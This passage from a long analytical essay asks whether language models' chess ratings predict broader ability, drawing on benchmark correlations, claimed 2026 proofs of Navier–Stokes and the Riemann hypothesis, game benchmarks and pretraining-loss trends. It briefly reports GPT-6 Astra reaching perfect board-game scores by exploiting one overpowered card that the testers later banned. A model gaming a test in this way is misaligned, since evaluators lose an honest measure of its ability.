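That would support using chess as a sign of general ability, but the evidence is thin. The post acknowledges that many pairs of tests had only a few models in common. The method also measures each model against the others that took the same test, so a model from 2025 looks strong on a test that mostly older models took and weak on one that mostly newer models took. The method can therefore group two tests together because the same generation of models took them, even if the tests require quite different skills.

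Epoch AI can use chess in the index and still think chess has little broader significance, because a skill that matters little in itself can be evidence of general ability. In the same way, a doctor can learn something about a patient's health from grip strength.

### Why the correlations exist

The strength of the correlations doesn't show what causes them, because test scores would look much the same under two different explanations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

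To look for differences, Epoch AI broke the scores down into independent patterns of variation. Every listed test counted positively toward the largest pattern, which accounted for about half of the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second pattern were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this hadn't also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

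Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still finds Claude stronger at software than its overall index implies. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come within a point of their overall index there. Researchers also disagree about whether there is one general ability. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models' scores, one that found a single underlying factor and one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

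In the deep world, a model's chess should improve whenever its general ability does, even if its developer ignores the game. In the contingent world, it improves when the developer supplies chess data or rewards good moves, and it can stagnate or get worse when the developer focuses on other things. GPT-5.5 scores below the older o3 on ChessBenchLLM, which fits the contingent world better, unless the test setup caused the drop.

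Epoch AI suggests telling the worlds apart by finding an unusual task that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. Chess is a poor candidate, even with new positions, because GPT-4's training data included chess games.

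## Did chess ratings foretell what the models can do elsewhere?

The best Gemini rating on ChessBenchLLM rose by 65 points between February and November 2026, well within the margin of error, and so did not reflect language models' progress in mathematics over the same period. In May, a language model first solved a fairly famous open problem. Language models then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

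Language models succeeded at research mathematics without first becoming superhuman at chess, a result that doesn't follow from either side's argument. If general learners pass human level by practising, models should have become superhuman at chess early, because practice is easier to arrange in chess than almost anywhere else. And if weak chess shows that models can't reason at length, they should have failed at research mathematics.

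### Chess ratings beside other results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of that model, gives dozens of scores for Astra and its rivals but none for chess. Scores from three of its tests appear below: FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) and AutomationBench (office work). The tax scores come from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, in which a model has to investigate a client's records, notice what the client overlooked and meet 95% of the grading criteria. The chess ratings come from ChessBenchLLM. A dash marks a missing result.

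| Model | Chess | Mathematics | Programming | Office work | Tax work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,587 | 83.0% | 37.3% | 18.1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,996 | 97.6% | 57.9% | 41.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,867 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | – | – | 3.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,243 | – | – | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, had no chess rating by mid-November.

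Only Sol and GPT-6 Astra have both a chess rating and the other scores, which is too few for a correlation. Astra beats Sol in every column where both appear, as one would expect of a newer model. But the Princeton team rated Sol at 2,071, also on a Lichess scale, which is higher than Astra's 1,996. So whether chess ranks the two models in the same order as the other scores depends on which chess test we use.

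Evidence from outside OpenAI also supports the office scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models from many companies, found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on simulated projects lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files. By the Elo formula, Astra should win about 63% of comparisons with the older model.

Google's lead in chess doesn't seem to extend to other fields. Google's Carbon is rated almost 250 points above Astra, but Carbon's sibling Argon did worse than Astra at tax work. Argon also scored 166 to Astra's 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is weak evidence, since Argon may play chess quite differently from Carbon.

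GPT-5.5 is a better example of a mismatch. ChessBenchLLM rates it about as low as a player that moves at random. Yet it scored 162 on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index, and Mantell and Stewart report that this was still ahead of every open-weight model six months later. LLM Chess rated GPT-5.5 far higher than ChessBenchLLM did, so the low rating may come partly from the test setup. Either way, that rating would have been a poor guide to the model's skill with software.

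### Mathematics before chess

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on 8 September. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Each Millennium problem carries a $1 million prize.

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on a rival proof at the time, and critics accused OpenAI of bullying them. On 20 November the two announced a stronger solution.

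On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the usual estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

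The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof checkers and confirmed it. The proof is much harder for people to read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

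Neither result can be matched cleanly to a chess rating, because the systems behind them may differ from the models that ChessBenchLLM tested. The match is closer for GPT-6 Astra, which plays chess like a strong club player and has contributed to work on prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. OpenAI says that Astra then helped lower it to 186, and that the model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for over 80 years.

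People still contributed to some of this work. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, and mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is right, a human solved the problem at about the same time. But OpenAI also released 706 significant results at once in October, and no human mathematician has ever produced anything like that. AI seems to have passed the best humans at important parts of mathematics while the best language model was still about 700 points below the best human chess players.

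This counts against the sceptics' inference. Their observations about illegal moves and blunders were mostly correct, but they mistakenly treated chess as a minimum requirement for hard reasoning in general.

The optimists can claim that general models did become superhuman in some fields, but their argument wrongly implied that chess would be among the first. The most likely reason it wasn't is that AI companies had little to gain from chess. Queen gained over 900 points in seven rounds of training at a university, so a large company could probably have built a grandmaster-level model by now if it had wanted to. A mediocre chess rating may mainly reflect how little effort a developer put into chess.

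Others besides chess watchers failed to predict this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Williams, experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Hofstadter once mistook skill at chess for a sign of broader ability, and there is a risk of repeating that mistake with mathematics. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams points out that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model might prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

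### Other games

Chess may be a better guide to other games than to mathematics. In Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it wins 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Mantell and Stewart report a similar gap in the 2026 sequel, about which the models have less knowledge, with Astra winning 35% of runs and top humans about 95%.

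Models have even more trouble with the strategy game StarCraft. In 171 matches between agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, no model played above beginner level, and Swerdlow found in *Brood War Bench* that some kept thinking instead of acting while the opponent destroyed them. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) instead gave each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. Astra's programs were the best, but they won only 7% of games against the three strongest human-written programs. The people who wrote those three had far more than an hour, so the comparison is rather unfair to the models.

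In both games the best humans remain well ahead of the best models, as they do in chess.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A chess rating can't separate learning from earlier exposure, because models have seen chess before. Two newer tests use games that models are unlikely to know and measure how much experience a model needs to learn them, which is much closer to the claim in step 3.

ARC-AGI-3 contains turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. Before the test opened, its makers had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. A model that finds the solution by trying everything will use far more actions than this and score lower.

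OpenAI's announcement lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. That comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI ran the two models differently. In a Hacker News reply to kibae's post *GPT-6 Astra*, intenex quoted an estimate from OpenAI's scorecard that Sol would score about 30% in Astra's setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the score depends on the setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its own written notes between turns, and Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort. When the system also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in number of actions even after models could solve the games.

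Copying game records can't easily explain this result, because the scored games are not public, though developers can still train models on the public games or on similar ones. The human baseline is the median member of the public, so beating it is much easier than beating the best humans. The games also have a fixed goal and always respond to an action in the same way, which is often not true of real work. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it doesn't prove Astra is AGI.

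In a separate trial where Astra could run code, it wrote its own search programs, planners and models of each game. A language model that can write its own search program doesn't have to rely on its first judgment of a position, so a chess rating measured without such tools will understate what the model can do with a computer.

**Ten attempts at a board game.** EBR-bench tests practice more directly. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the design: a model plays the opening part of an obscure wilderness board game ten times, with the rulebook and a folder for its own notes. There are 21 objectives, which the model has to discover. Only the last two playthroughs count, and the better of them gives the score. To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs the model with no chance to practise:

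learning score = best of the last 2 playthroughs out of 10 − best of 2 without practice

Both terms use the better of two attempts. If the first term used the best of all ten attempts, luck alone would make it look as if the model had learned.

When the test began in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) traces much of this to "fatigue", a penalty that removes cards from the player's 24-card deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The figures fit a simple formula:

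rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

where f is the average fatigue per round. An expert keeps f to about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, not much better than the 5.3 that random play allows. They also stuck to a few kinds of deck when they had plenty of spare attempts for trying others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated over 1,600 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ChessBenchLLM, but neither model got better at Earthborne Rangers by playing it. The large difference in chess rating was therefore not matched by a difference in their ability to learn from experience.

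Then the results changed quickly. Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI's best human player had also used the card, but Epoch AI banned it. By October, several leading models were gaining two or three objectives from practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one setting. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

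The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed the human trial, and Epoch AI measured their learning by subtracting their results in the first two playthroughs from those in the last two. Participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. Developers may also have trained models on similar games since July. Still, this test showed a change within a few months that chess ratings did not.

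The same idea works for tasks outside games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents feedback as they work on long tasks and tracks how they improve during the run. It reports that its 134 tasks would take a human expert an average of 57 hours each. It finds that learning speed doubles about every three months across model generations.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement depends on skill at making AI, so evidence from AI laboratories bears on step 5 far more than any game does.

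One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Better training methods lower the loss, so if AI were speeding up pretraining research, the loss should start falling faster.

In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

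The faster fall doesn't show what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would produce the same sudden bend without help from AI. The measurement may also explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, though he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

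Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the gap largely to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief scientist makes the same criticism of loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, but he still considers loss an excellent research tool.

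Trends in broader measures haven't bent in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Anthropic's models did start improving faster on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, and some people credit AI coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Perhaps both companies got the same boost, a year apart, from training models to reason.

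So the trends are consistent with AI speeding up its own development, but also with other explanations. Tests of research ability should be easier to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But Owen (2026) gives an early answer of "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

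*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a particularly direct test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a tiny sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the same study, reasonably points out that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers, where models do best.

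Epoch AI got similar results when it tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research articles and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models were good at coding and data analysis but fell short when a task required judgement about which experiment to run or what a result meant.

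This matters for recursive self-improvement because the slowest part of the work limits the whole. If AI does a share a of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose that engineering takes 60% of research time and AI does it ten times faster. Research as a whole then goes about 2.2 times faster, and even instant engineering would raise that only to 2.5. So Anthropic's figure of over 80% for the share of merged code written by AI doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. Epoch AI has divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating those ratings every few months would show whether fewer tasks still depend on people.
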